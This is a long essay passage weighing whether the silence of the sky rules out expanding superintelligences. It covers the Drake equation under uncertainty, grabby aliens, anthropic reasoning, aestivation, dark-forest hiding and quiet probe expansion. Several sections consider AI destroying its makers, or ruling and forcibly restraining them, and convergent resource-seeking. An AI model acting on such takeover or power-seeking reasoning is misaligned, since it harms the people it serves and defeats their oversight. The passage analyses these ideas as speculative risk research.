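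R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. f_l is the share of habitable planets that develop life, f_i is the share of those that develop intelligence, and f_c is the share of those that develop detectable technology. L is the number of years a civilization stays detectable.

People usually enter a single best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses an invented example to show why this misleads. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligence arises around a star, and each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if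 we repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time.

Both calculations give an average of 100 civilizations, but in the second, a few high draws pull the average up and the median is only about 9. Best guesses give the right average but don't show how often the number is close to zero.

### From best guesses to probabilities

Sandberg and colleagues applied this method to the real equation in two ways. They first collected published estimates of each factor, then repeatedly drew one estimate per factor at random and multiplied the draws. The published values of N itself range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64 percent exceed 100. The recombined values have a median of 100, but 30 percent are below 1, the paper's threshold for being alone in the Galaxy, and 10 percent are below one in ten billion, its threshold for being alone in the observable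 universe.

They then replaced the published guesses with their own judgement of what scientists know. For most factors, they spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude (factors of ten), for example from 100 years to 10 billion years for L. They handled the origin of life separately, as a chance event that happens at some rate λ per unit of volume and time. If a planet has a volume V of suitable material for a time t, the probability that life begins there is

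f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt).

Nobody knows λ, the rate at which life begins, to within a hundred orders of magnitude. If life began when a large molecule assembled by chance, the expected waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's size, so even moderate uncertainty about that size makes the rate extremely uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues gave λVt, the expected number of origins per planet, a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

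With these inputs, the mean of N is 27 million but the median is 0.32. The probability that we are alone is 52 percent in the Galaxy and 38 percent in the observable universe. Even if every factor except the origin of life takes its most optimistic published value, these probabilities are still 41 and 32 percent.

All this comes before considering the silence. The paper then applies Bayes' rule to several versions of it:

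| Evidence considered | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found in a random sample of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in about 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has ever reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The galaxy survey would be stronger evidence if expansion were more likely. The calculation assigns a 50 percent chance that using a whole galaxy's energy is possible and, if it is, a 1 percent chance that a given civilization does so.

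The last row matters most for an expansive superintelligence, but it holds only if we would recognize a settled galaxy. If there were a 20 percent chance that we would miss every such settlement, the 99.6 percent figure would fall to a little over 80 percent. The possibility of a restrained superintelligence would lower the figure in much the same way, so these figures can't rule one out.

The silence also changes the likely values of the individual factors, especially the most uncertain ones. The median of f_l falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence, while the median of L at most halves. Sandberg and colleagues therefore guess that the Great Filter lies behind us, in the origin of life, and that the silence is weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

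### How much depends on the origin of life

A standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude gives a 50 percent chance that life begins at least once on a typical habitable planet, a 42 percent chance that it begins on fewer than one in ten billion such planets, and an 8 percent chance of something in between. The model therefore comes close to assuming that life is either nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere, and the 38 percent mostly reflects how much probability its builders gave the second possibility.

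De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, rejects this range. He argues that a theory is untestable if it makes life so rare that it needs a multiverse far larger than the observable universe. Under his own range, which has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, the chance that there is no detectable intelligence, biological or artificial, is 36 percent for the Galaxy and 0.13 percent for the observable universe.

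His objection gives little reason for confidence, since a theory can be true even if we can't test it, and he calls his own choice pragmatic. He also tried a range centred on a much lower value, with life beginning on about one habitable planet in 2 × 10¹⁷, and a standard deviation of roughly nine orders of magnitude. The chance of an empty Galaxy rose to about 95 percent, and of an empty universe to about 70 percent. So the conclusion requires only a reasonable chance that life is extremely rare, not 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty, and nobody has the evidence to exclude that chance.

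We should therefore treat the 38 percent as a rough statement of ignorance. Anyone who finds the silence astonishing must have been sure that life is common. Even a rough 38 percent undermines a confident version of premise 2, which says that a superintelligence could have arisen within reach by now.

### Civilizations that block later ones

The Drake equation treats civilizations as if they never affected one another. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) instead model "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, last until another grabby civilization displaces them, and prevent new grabby civilizations from arising inside their territory. An expanding superintelligence would qualify as grabby, whether it served its makers or had destroyed them.

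The model rests on an idea the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Humans appeared about 5 billion years after Earth formed, roughly half the Sun's lifetime of 10 billion years. Carter reasoned that if evolution usually produced intelligence much faster than that, we should have appeared when Earth was younger. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do tend to produce it late. He inferred that our evolution included at least one "hard step". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines this as an essential step that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

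The chance of completing one hard step is roughly proportional to the time available, T. The chance of completing n such steps in sequence is therefore roughly proportional to Tⁿ. If intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is about a million times as likely to produce it. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a cell must usually acquire several unlikely mutations before it becomes cancerous.

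This power law makes humanity seem strangely early. About 95 percent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so most intelligent life should appear around those stars in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, and small stars are as suitable as large ones, we are among the first 1 percent of intelligent life to appear. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that arises in empty space has to do so before then.

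The model has three parameters:

- **The number of hard steps.** In the model, the time before the first hard step, the gaps between steps and the time left over at the end all have the same average length. Earth's total window is about 5.4 billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12.5 steps, and Earth will stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion, which suggests 3.9. The paper uses 6 as its middle estimate.
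- **How often grabby civilizations arise.** The paper treats today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin.
- **How fast they expand.** Slow expanders would leave huge altered regions visible in our sky, usually much larger than the full Moon. We see none, so the paper infers that they move at more than half the speed of light. Above roughly three quarters of the speed of light, an empty sky becomes more likely than not, because many of the civilizations we might have seen would already have arrived, and we would not be here.

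From these, the paper estimates that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants would meet a grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated outcomes lies between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years.

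In this model, superintelligences could be active across nearly half the universe and our sky would still look empty. The model also makes quiet civilizations near us unlikely. There would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one for even one other civilization ever to have arisen in our Galaxy, and more than ten million for one to be active here now, assuming each lasts a million years. Ratios that high would be bad news for humanity, because they would mean that a civilization like ours has very little chance of ever becoming grabby.

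### Objections to the grabby model

Hanson and colleagues use our date as a sample of when grabby civilizations originate, even though we may never become grabby. They defend this by comparing it to guessing how high you could jump on a strange planet. You can learn about the planet's gravity from the guess even if you stay on the ground. This defense works as long as civilizations like ours become grabby at the same rate in every era, which the model assumes.

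The claim that we are early is less secure. It depends on planets around small, long-lived stars being able to produce intelligence, and many astronomers doubt this because of stellar flares and lost atmospheres. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we are still among roughly the first 11 percent, assuming six hard steps, which isn't much of a coincidence.

Ivliev objects to the assumption that expanding civilizations would be visible. The empty sky suggests that loud galaxy-wide civilizations are rare or absent, but it does not rule out machines that expand quietly. Hanson and colleagues accept part of this. If alien regions look only slightly different from the rest, they say, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast those regions grow, and astronomers should look for faint circular borders. The model does not cover a restrained superintelligence that hid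 its presence from us, because grabby civilizations, by definition, visibly change the regions they control.

Tristan Cook extended the model in 2022 by treating its parameters as uncertain and comparing the results under different rules for reasoning about our own existence.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge the basis of the hard-steps model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, at intervals averaging 0.84 billion years, and Carter's theory predicts this even spacing. But a step may look unique for reasons other than difficulty. For example, several lineages might have taken it before all but one died out.

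Carter had dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason why it would then have taken so long on Earth. Mills and colleagues propose that Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals and humans, and that each could arise only after geological and biological changes made the environment suitable. On this view, we arrived soon after the conditions allowed it. They present this as a testable alternative to hard steps and do not claim to have disproved them.

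If they are right, planets around long-lived stars lose their million-fold advantage, the grabby model loses its first parameter, and much of the puzzle it was meant to solve disappears. But the silence becomes harder to explain, because intelligence should be more common wherever planets go through similar changes. Kipping criticizes the grabby model for relying on hard steps and assumes only that self-spreading machines arise at a constant rate in each galaxy, so his finding that this rate must be tiny would still hold.

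### Two rules for reasoning about our own existence

These models all use our existence as evidence, and researchers disagree about how to do that. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they create one person, in room 1. If it lands tails, they create 100 people, in rooms 1 to 100. You wake up in one of these rooms and can't see its number.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who actually exist. Someone would wake in a room whether the coin landed heads or tails, so your waking isn't evidence for either, and the chance of tails stays at 50 percent. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who might have existed. Of those 101 possible people, 100 are in the tails case, so the chance of tails is about 99 percent.

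Then you learn that you are in room 1. Under self-sampling, you were certain to be there if the coin landed heads and had a 1 percent chance of being there if it landed tails, so the chance of tails falls to about 1 percent. Under self-indication, it falls to 50 percent.

Kipping shows what each rule implies about machines that make the places they take over uninhabitable. If they arise at a rate λ per galaxy, they have by now taken a share of the universe equal to

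f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where k depends on their speed and on when they could first arise. Under self-sampling, our existence says almost nothing about f, since even a nearly full universe has a few gaps with observers in them. Self-indication favours universes with many observers like us. If civilizations and machines become more common together, the number of such observers is proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is highest when the machines have taken about 63 percent of the universe.

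Without self-indication, or some other reason such as human earliness to expect a partly filled universe, we should expect the universe to be either nearly empty of expanders or nearly full of them. A partly filled universe requires λ, the rate at which expanders appear, to fall within a narrow range. If expanders fill half the universe at one value of λ, they fill 99.9 percent at ten times that value and about 7 percent at a tenth of it. The inputs of Sandberg and colleagues give less than a 1 percent chance to any particular tenfold range for the rate at which life begins.

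*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) uses self-indication to predict whether we should see expanding civilizations in the sky. Olson first spreads his uncertainty about how often they appear evenly over orders of magnitude. Self-indication favours high rates, but at very high rates one would have overrun our Galaxy before humans evolved. This leaves a narrow range of rates, in which an average of one expander would have reached us by now. The probability that at least one is visible is 1 − (v/c)³, where v is the expansion speed. The same formula gives the share of expanding minds we could see before they arrived. The probability is high for slow expanders and close to zero near the speed of light. Nobody has searched thoroughly at extragalactic distances, so the prediction for slow expanders remains untested.

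Katja Grace argued in 2010 that self-indication also places the Great Filter ahead of us. Two hypothetical universes, each with a billion suitable planets, illustrate the argument. In the first, the Filter comes early, so only one planet reaches our stage, and its inhabitants expand. In the second, it comes late, so 1,000 planets reach our stage, but the inhabitants of only one expand. Since each universe has one expanding civilization, the sky looks equally quiet from most places in both. But the second has 1,000 times as many civilizations like ours, so self-indication favours it by 1,000 to 1. If we live in the second universe, our chance of ever expanding is one in 1,000.

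Grace's conclusion contradicts the guess by Sandberg and colleagues that the Filter is behind us because, unlike Grace, they don't give extra weight to universes with more observers. I wouldn't rely much on her conclusion, since the same rule gives even more weight to hypotheses in which vast numbers of simulated people have experiences like ours. In a simulation, the sky might look empty only because its makers left other civilizations out.

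### Whether AI could be the Great Filter

If the Filter lies ahead, AI is an obvious candidate. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) quotes Michael Garrett's estimate that a communicating civilization lasts only 100 to 200 years, because AI brings disaster before the civilization can settle other planets. Such a short lifetime would explain why we hear no radio signals. If a new civilization appeared in the Galaxy every 1,000 years and lasted 150, the Galaxy would usually contain none.

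It does much less to explain why nobody has expanded. At that rate, five million civilizations would have arisen and died out in five billion years, each leaving behind the AI that destroyed it. For even odds that none of those AIs spread through the Galaxy, each must have had less than a one in seven million chance of doing so. Grace, Hanson and Sandberg have all responded to the idea that AI is the Filter by arguing that an AI able to destroy its makers would probably expand, and that we would see it. Garrett describes machine civilizations as "especially well-adapted to space exploration". One reader of the Centauri Dreams article found it illogical that he expects AI to advance space technology but never to use it.

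In his model, De Visscher counts the invention of a lasting AI as an extra filter, as hard to pass as the development of interstellar communication. But he also gives AIs a median lifetime of a million years, against 1,000 for biological civilizations. The two effects roughly cancel, so the modeled Galaxy has about as many detectable AIs as biological civilizations.

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, argues that even if most advanced species had given up worldly gain, one of them might carelessly build a superintelligence that wanted resources. He concludes that such accidents could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. If such a superintelligence spread fast, it would also be much closer than it looked.

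The reply to Garrett has two limits. First, we could not expect to see an AI that expanded at nearly the speed of light, because it would give almost no warning. Second, the reply shows only that AI is probably not the reason we see no other civilizations, not that AI is safe. If the Filter is the origin of life, AI could destroy every civilization that builds it without changing what we observe, because very few civilizations would exist to build it.

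Some versions of Garrett's idea could still be true. AI might cause a nuclear war or help somebody make a deadly pathogen, and then stop working because nobody was left to run the power stations. For this to happen, AI would have to become dangerous long before it could operate without people, and those civilizations must never have built a superintelligence that could survive alone. That is plausible for one civilization but hard to believe of millions. Or an AI might destroy its makers and then not spread into space, but nearly every such AI would need a motive to stay where it was, and would have to keep that motive for as long as it lasted.

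### What failed safety strategies would have left behind

If the Filter lies ahead and many earlier civilizations foresaw it, they would have tried to save themselves, and most must have failed. Miller and Felton argued in 2017 that the absence of any trace of those failures can help us choose between strategies.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 earlier civilizations each had a 10 percent chance of having tried a strategy that leaves no trace when it fails, such as a treaty to limit AI. We assume that any survivors would have become visible, and we initially consider a success rate of 5 percent as likely as one of 0.1 percent. The chance of seeing no survivors would be less than 1 percent at the higher rate and about 90 percent at the lower one. Seeing no survivors therefore lowers the probability that the treaty has a 5 percent success rate from 50 percent to less than 1 percent.

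A strategy such as launching long-lived beacons would leave a trace whether or not it worked. Seeing no beacons suggests that nobody within view has tried it, so we can't infer from their absence how well it works. Other things being equal, we should prefer beacons to the treaty.

However, if each of the 1,000 civilizations had a 10 percent chance of launching beacons, at least one would almost certainly have done so. Perhaps beacons are harder to build than they seem, or disaster usually comes first, or our searches have missed them. The simplest explanation is that the 1,000 civilizations never existed. In that case, our failure to detect beacons is no evidence against the treaty either.

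## Whether a superintelligence would want to expand

If other superintelligences have arisen within reach, either they had reasons to stay small or something stopped them from growing. Nobody has observed one, so any claim about what one would want depends on reasoning about goals in general.

### Why almost any goal seems to need stars

The case for expansion rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means. Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 expected such agents to seek resources, preserve themselves, improve their own abilities and keep their goals unchanged. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a traveller who finds giant metal pipes and high-voltage superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can't tell what the structure is for, but would still guess that somebody built it for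 a purpose, since many purposes require power.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilization that values happiness could use more matter and energy to support more happy minds, and one that values knowledge could use them to calculate and store more. By their estimates, the stars in a typical supercluster (a very large group of galaxies) have about 700 times the mass of its planets and other solid bodies. A mind that stayed on its home planet would give up nearly all of this matter and energy.

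A superintelligence that waits to expand also loses resources. The Sun turns about four million tonnes of mass into light every second, whether or not anyone uses the light. Within about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut off our local group of galaxies from all others.

The argument is much stronger for some goals than for others. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, an agent that wants to make one paperclip gains almost nothing from a second star, while an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible gains from every star it can reach.

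### What Gallow's criticism leaves standing

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If someone replies that a superintelligence could get rich with little sacrifice, Gallow answers that they are already assuming something about its desires, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants.

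He then tests the thesis with decision theory. His agent, Sia, is perfectly rational and has randomly chosen desires. We have no reason to expect her to prefer any possible world to any other, and we can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes another. If Sia has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them would give her a galaxy.

With more options, some patterns do appear. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread in how much she might like an act is proportional to

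√(p₁² + p₂² + … ),

where each p is the probability of one outcome. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. The certain act is therefore more likely to be her favourite, and also more likely to be the one she likes least. Gallow also finds that Sia tends to keep her desires unchanged and to prefer acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, better technology or resources, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

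The preference for later choices matters most for expansion. Suppose one act leads to a single final outcome and another lets Sia choose later among three. If her desires are random, the second act lets her reach her favourite of the four outcomes three times out of four. Gallow warns that having more choices is not the same as having more resources, but expansion probably brings both. A mind that has spread to other galaxies can usually still leave their stars alone, but one that stays at home permanently loses the option of using them.

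Random desires are also a strange model of a mind that somebody built. If Sia's desires are random, we can't infer how much she would like a world with eleven paperclips from how much she likes one with ten. Most goals that people would give a machine aren't like this. There is always more disease to cure or another theorem to prove, and more resources usually help. Gallow accepts that training might produce more predictable desires but sets this aside because he is testing what follows from rationality alone.

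His results also do little to explain the silence. He proves that in a realistic one-off decision with n options, Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given option. If the options are to expand visibly, expand quietly or stay at home, the chance that she expands visibly is at least 25 percent. With twenty such minds, the chance that none expands visibly is at most about 0.3 percent. Bostrom's warning depends on expansion being likely for the particular mind we build, but the argument from silence requires only that a few minds out of many expand.

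*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes a different part of the thesis, the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. If this is right, a mind that set out to fill the Galaxy might lose interest and stop. But a mind that had stayed quiet for a million years might equally start to expand, so the argument does not make silence more likely.

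### Waiting for a colder universe

The explanation Sandberg and colleagues proposed in 2017 is that advanced civilizations are asleep. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. It starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information requires at least

E = kT ln 2

joules, where T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat and k is Boltzmann's constant. A well-designed computer can avoid most erasures, but it still has to correct errors and clear memory for new work.

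Empty space is now at about 3 kelvin. It will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a floor of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule used then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Earth's mass-energy alone could then power about 100 times as many erasures as the mass-energy of the observable universe could now.

The practical gain would be much smaller. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that at the lowest temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from erasing a single bit. Their more realistic design would start computing in about 270 billion years, at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin. By Landauer's formula, a joule could then erase about 300 million times as many bits as it can now, which still gives a patient superintelligence a good reason to wait.

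An aestivating civilization would still expand before it went to sleep, to secure its resources, and it would leave machines to guard them. The sky could still look natural, because the civilization could let the stars burn in the meantime. Fusion turns only about 0.07 percent of a typical star's mass into light, and a mature technology might extract energy from the rest.

The hypothesis is partly testable. A civilization that wanted to save as much mass-energy as possible might stop galaxies from colliding, since collisions throw material into intergalactic space. Diverting one galaxy over a billion years would give off as much light as 500 trillion Suns. Nobody has seen anything like this, so any sleeping civilizations nearby must care little about such losses.

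Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument for waiting is mistaken about where the disorder from erasing information has to go. Landauer's principle requires it to go somewhere, but not into the cold background of space. Suppose a civilization has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running between them can power the erasures and put the disorder into the cold rock until both reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends on how far the rocks are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space, so the civilization would gain nothing by waiting.

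Waiting starts to pay only when everything the civilization controls has reached the same temperature and it has to use the background as its cold side. If its store of matter is r times as hot as the background, the number of erasures it can make is proportional to

r − 1 − ln r.

A store 100 times as hot as space gives about 94 units. If the civilization waits until space has cooled enough to make the store 10,000 times as hot, it gives about 9,990. If the civilization instead used the store early and kept drawing on it as space cooled, it would gain almost nothing beyond the 94 units, because the store would cool along with space. But the civilization could avoid waiting by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using that as a new cold reservoir. This would take more matter, so Bennett and colleagues see the cooling of the universe as an extra reason to take control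 of as much of it as possible.

They warn that their model simplifies cosmology in ways that might undermine both sides. But the rebuttal looks right under the physics they share with Sandberg and colleagues. The universe is full of hot stars surrounded by cold space, so it is far from the state in which waiting would help. And even if the original hypothesis were correct, it would predict that somebody had already claimed the stars.

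### Minds that turn inward or have had enough

John Smart's transcension hypothesis holds that advanced civilizations move inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computation. Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* mentions Smart's suggestion that they would settle near black holes, where time runs more slowly than far away. For a machine hovering about 1 percent of the horizon's radius outside a non-rotating black hole, ten years would pass in the outside universe for every year on board. This would shorten the wait for distant events but also give any rival far from the hole ten times as long to prepare.

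Ivliev answers that turning inward doesn't remove the need for backups. A mind concentrated in one place could lose everything in a single disaster. He argues that sending copies elsewhere is rational if

pV > c,

where p is the probability of such a disaster over a billion years, V is the value of surviving it and c is the cost of the copies. The cost could be tiny. He counts about 10,000 targets within 100 light years, and sending one of his 10-kilogram probes to each would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a billionth of a second, ignoring waste and braking.

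A superintelligence might prefer to have no copies of itself if it feared that a copy many light years away might change and become a rival. But it could avoid this risk by sending an archive with no ability to act.

In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, published in Scientific American, Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that machine minds may lack ambition. Natural selection favored ancestors of ours that competed and spread, but Rees and Livio think machines will develop without it. Machines therefore need not be aggressive or expansionist, and might live quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years.

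Machines need not inherit human drives, but instrumental convergence does not depend on drives, because an agent can want more energy as a means to its goal. Selection can also begin again among machines once some of them copy themselves. If 999 minds out of 1,000 are content to contemplate and one sends out self-replicating probes, nearly all the machines in the Galaxy will eventually be descended from that one and will tend to resemble it.

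In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) accepts that evolution would shape machines but expects it to make them more cooperative. Hunters who kill a large animal can't eat it all, so they lose little by sharing the meat, and they get help in return when a hunt fails. As societies grow richer, each extra unit of wealth matters less and sharing becomes easier. In studies, human life satisfaction rises only with the logarithm of income. Vallstrom suggests that a very rich society of superintelligences would have no reason to colonize a whole galaxy.

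Backups show how returns can diminish. If each copy of a machine has a 90 percent chance of surviving and the copies fail independently, two give a 99 percent chance that at least one survives, and six give 99.9999 percent. A mind that wanted only to be safe could stop after a few dozen copies.

Even so, logarithmic returns never stop. Each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, and going from one star to 100 billion takes about 37 doublings. Whether the later doublings are worthwhile depends on how much effort they take, and self-replicating machines would make that very little. Vallstrom's evidence about satisfaction also comes from humans, who can eat only so much and live in only so many houses. A mind that valued the number of happy beings, or of known digits of pi, would have no such limit. Cooperation is a reason to share with others, but it gives a mind little reason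 to leave an empty star alone.

### Hiding from rivals

A superintelligence that isn't content to stay quiet might still do so out of fear. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters who shoot anyone they find. This assumes that no civilization can be sure of another's intentions across interstellar distances, and that even a weak civilization might become dangerous if its technology suddenly leapt ahead. The safest policy is therefore to keep quiet and destroy anyone who doesn't. Lane thinks this avoids the usual objection that every civilization would have to share the same motive, since just one civilization acting this way would make the Galaxy dangerous for the others, whatever they believed.

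*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) presents the theory as a game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and an alien civilization that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike gives Earth an infinite loss and the aliens a positive payoff, and every other outcome is worth zero to both. Silence is then Earth's best choice, but only because the payoffs assume that striking has no downside for the aliens and that contact has no value. If a strike might fail, reveal where the attacker lives or alarm a third party, the aliens might do better to leave Earth alone.

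Fear of hostile civilizations can also be a reason to expand. Naudé quotes an argument by Miller and Felton that a peaceful species should colonize its neighbourhood in self-defence, because an aggressive one might otherwise arise there or take it first. A fearful civilization might also want to place sensors widely to detect threats.

A civilization can hide without staying at home, as long as it avoids making noise. Lane expects hidden civilizations to send out probes, because he thinks material resources are too hard to ship between stars but information is easy to send. A mind that used matter where it found it would also avoid having to ship it.

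The theory also implies that hunters destroy almost every noisy civilization quickly. Otherwise, we should sometimes see one that was still alive. To do this, hunters would need weapons or lookouts near almost every star where technology might appear, so they would have had to expand across the Galaxy first.

### Expanding without being seen

Ivliev thinks most expansion would be quiet for less dramatic reasons. He summarizes Sergey Popov's 2026 proposal that civilizations will hand their most complicated decisions to AI, which will reject galactic expansion if the motive is mainly prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees that a rational AI might see no point in a galactic empire, but he doesn't see why it would refuse to make backups. It might also want to preserve knowledge and genomes, study living planets or keep its options open.

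None of these purposes requires a Dyson swarm. Launching one probe a year would cover all 10,000 targets in 10,000 years. Ivliev estimates that if each successful probe then built two or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. He expects the probes to limit their own copying, because uncontrolled replication would be dangerous.

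This explains the missing waste heat better than most other explanations do, because a mind could act on its goals without doing anything we would have noticed. But the restraint has to last, since a network that can triple its numbers could also keep growing, and a single branch that started using all the material it found might become visible across the Galaxy. Ivliev takes the absence of known probes in the Solar System to mean that no old civilization of this kind arose close enough to reach us.

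### One exception is enough

Hart's requirement that a motive hold for every civilization applies to all these explanations. Suppose there have been 1,000 independent minds and each had a 99 percent chance of staying quiet throughout its existence. The chance that all of them stayed quiet is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For that chance to reach 50 percent, each mind would need about a 99.93 percent chance.

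The size of the problem depends on how many minds there have been:

| Number of independent minds | All quiet if each is 90% likely to be | If each is 99% likely | If each is 99.9% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.004% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |

If only superintelligences numbering about ten have ever existed, a strong tendency to stay quiet is enough to explain why we haven't seen one expand. But if there have been a million, and just one in a thousand chose to expand, about a thousand would have done so. Different minds could stay quiet for different reasons, so several partial explanations may work better together than any one alone, but they still have to cover nearly every case.

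The calculation assumes that the minds decide independently, which may be wrong. They might all discover the same fact about physics or ethics and draw the same conclusion from it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a fact exists and keeps all 1,000 minds quiet, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The chance of silence then rises from 0.004 percent to about 10 percent. One reason that would restrain every mind, even if it is unlikely to be true, therefore supports the case for restraint better than several reasons that would each restrain most minds.

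One early and powerful mind could also force the rest to stay quiet, so their choices would not be independent. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an aestivating civilization would leave machines behind to protect its resources from latecomers, perhaps by banning self-replicating probes. To an observer inside its territory, every civilization would seem to have independently chosen to stay at home. Humanity has never tried to launch such a probe, so we wouldn't have noticed the ban. In *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, Berezin (2019) similarly argues that a civilization that had restrained itself would still be in danger from others that hadn't, and so would have a reason to constrain younger ones by force.

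However, an enforcer must arise before its rivals and reach them before they become visible. Because a signal can take up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, the enforcer also needs machines with permission to act on their own near every place where a rival might appear. So at least one mind must have expanded on a huge scale, while using so little energy that nobody can see it.

The enforcer's territory also has to be very large. An enforcer that controlled only the Milky Way would not explain the quiet in the 100,000 or so other galaxies that astronomers have surveyed, unless those galaxies were empty or had their own enforcers that also preferred quiet.

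### Whether the silence shows that AI suppresses expansion

Some people go further and treat the silence as evidence about what AI usually does. They argue that civilizations like ours have probably arisen many times, and that biological beings would be too varied and badly coordinated for all of them to stay small, so something must have stopped them from expanding. Only an AI powerful enough to control its whole civilization could do this for billions of years, whether by persuading people, wiping them out or forcing them to stay within limits. Persuasion would have to work on everyone forever, and an AI that wiped people out would also have to keep itself small, so force seems the most likely method. On this view, many civilizations survive the Great Filter, but it keeps them small. People who hope for an AI that leaves humanity free to pursue its own ambitions would then have reason to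 worry, because the silence would be evidence that such AIs are rare.

Part of this argument is sound. If many civilizations exist and their AIs do not dominate them, the sky would be quiet only if neither the biological beings nor the machines had expanded. One ruler with stable preferences is a simpler explanation than millions of separate choices not to expand.

But the conclusion depends heavily on rejecting the possibility that we are alone or first. Suppose we begin with a 10 percent probability that AI typically suppresses expansion, and that if it does, the sky is certain to be quiet. If it doesn't and there have been 1,000 other civilizations, the chance of a quiet sky is 0.004 percent, as before. If there has been nobody else within reach, the sky is quiet in either case. The probability that AI typically suppresses expansion, given the silence, is then approximately

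0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9a),

where a is the prior probability that there has been nobody else.

If a is 1 percent, the silence raises the probability of suppression from 10 percent to about 92 percent. If a is 40 percent, close to the figure Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gave for being alone in the observable universe, the probability rises only to about 22 percent. The silence is therefore some evidence for suppression in both cases, but strong evidence only for someone who was already nearly sure that we have not always been alone.

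Proponents of the argument accept that humanity may be early but think it is much harder to show that we are first. This would be a fair point if we knew that the Galaxy would eventually produce many civilizations. If it produces only one, it is no coincidence that that civilization is first. And if expanding civilizations prevent others from arising in their territory, as Hanson and colleagues suppose, a civilization will usually find itself first in its own neighbourhood, because those that would have come later never arise.

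An AI that rules and restrains its makers, like one that destroys them, would explain the silence only if it also wanted to stay small. If 1,000 civilizations each built their own ruler, and each ruler had a 99 percent chance of wanting to stay small, the chance that none expanded would again be about 0.00004.

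## Reasons a superintelligence might have to leave humanity alone

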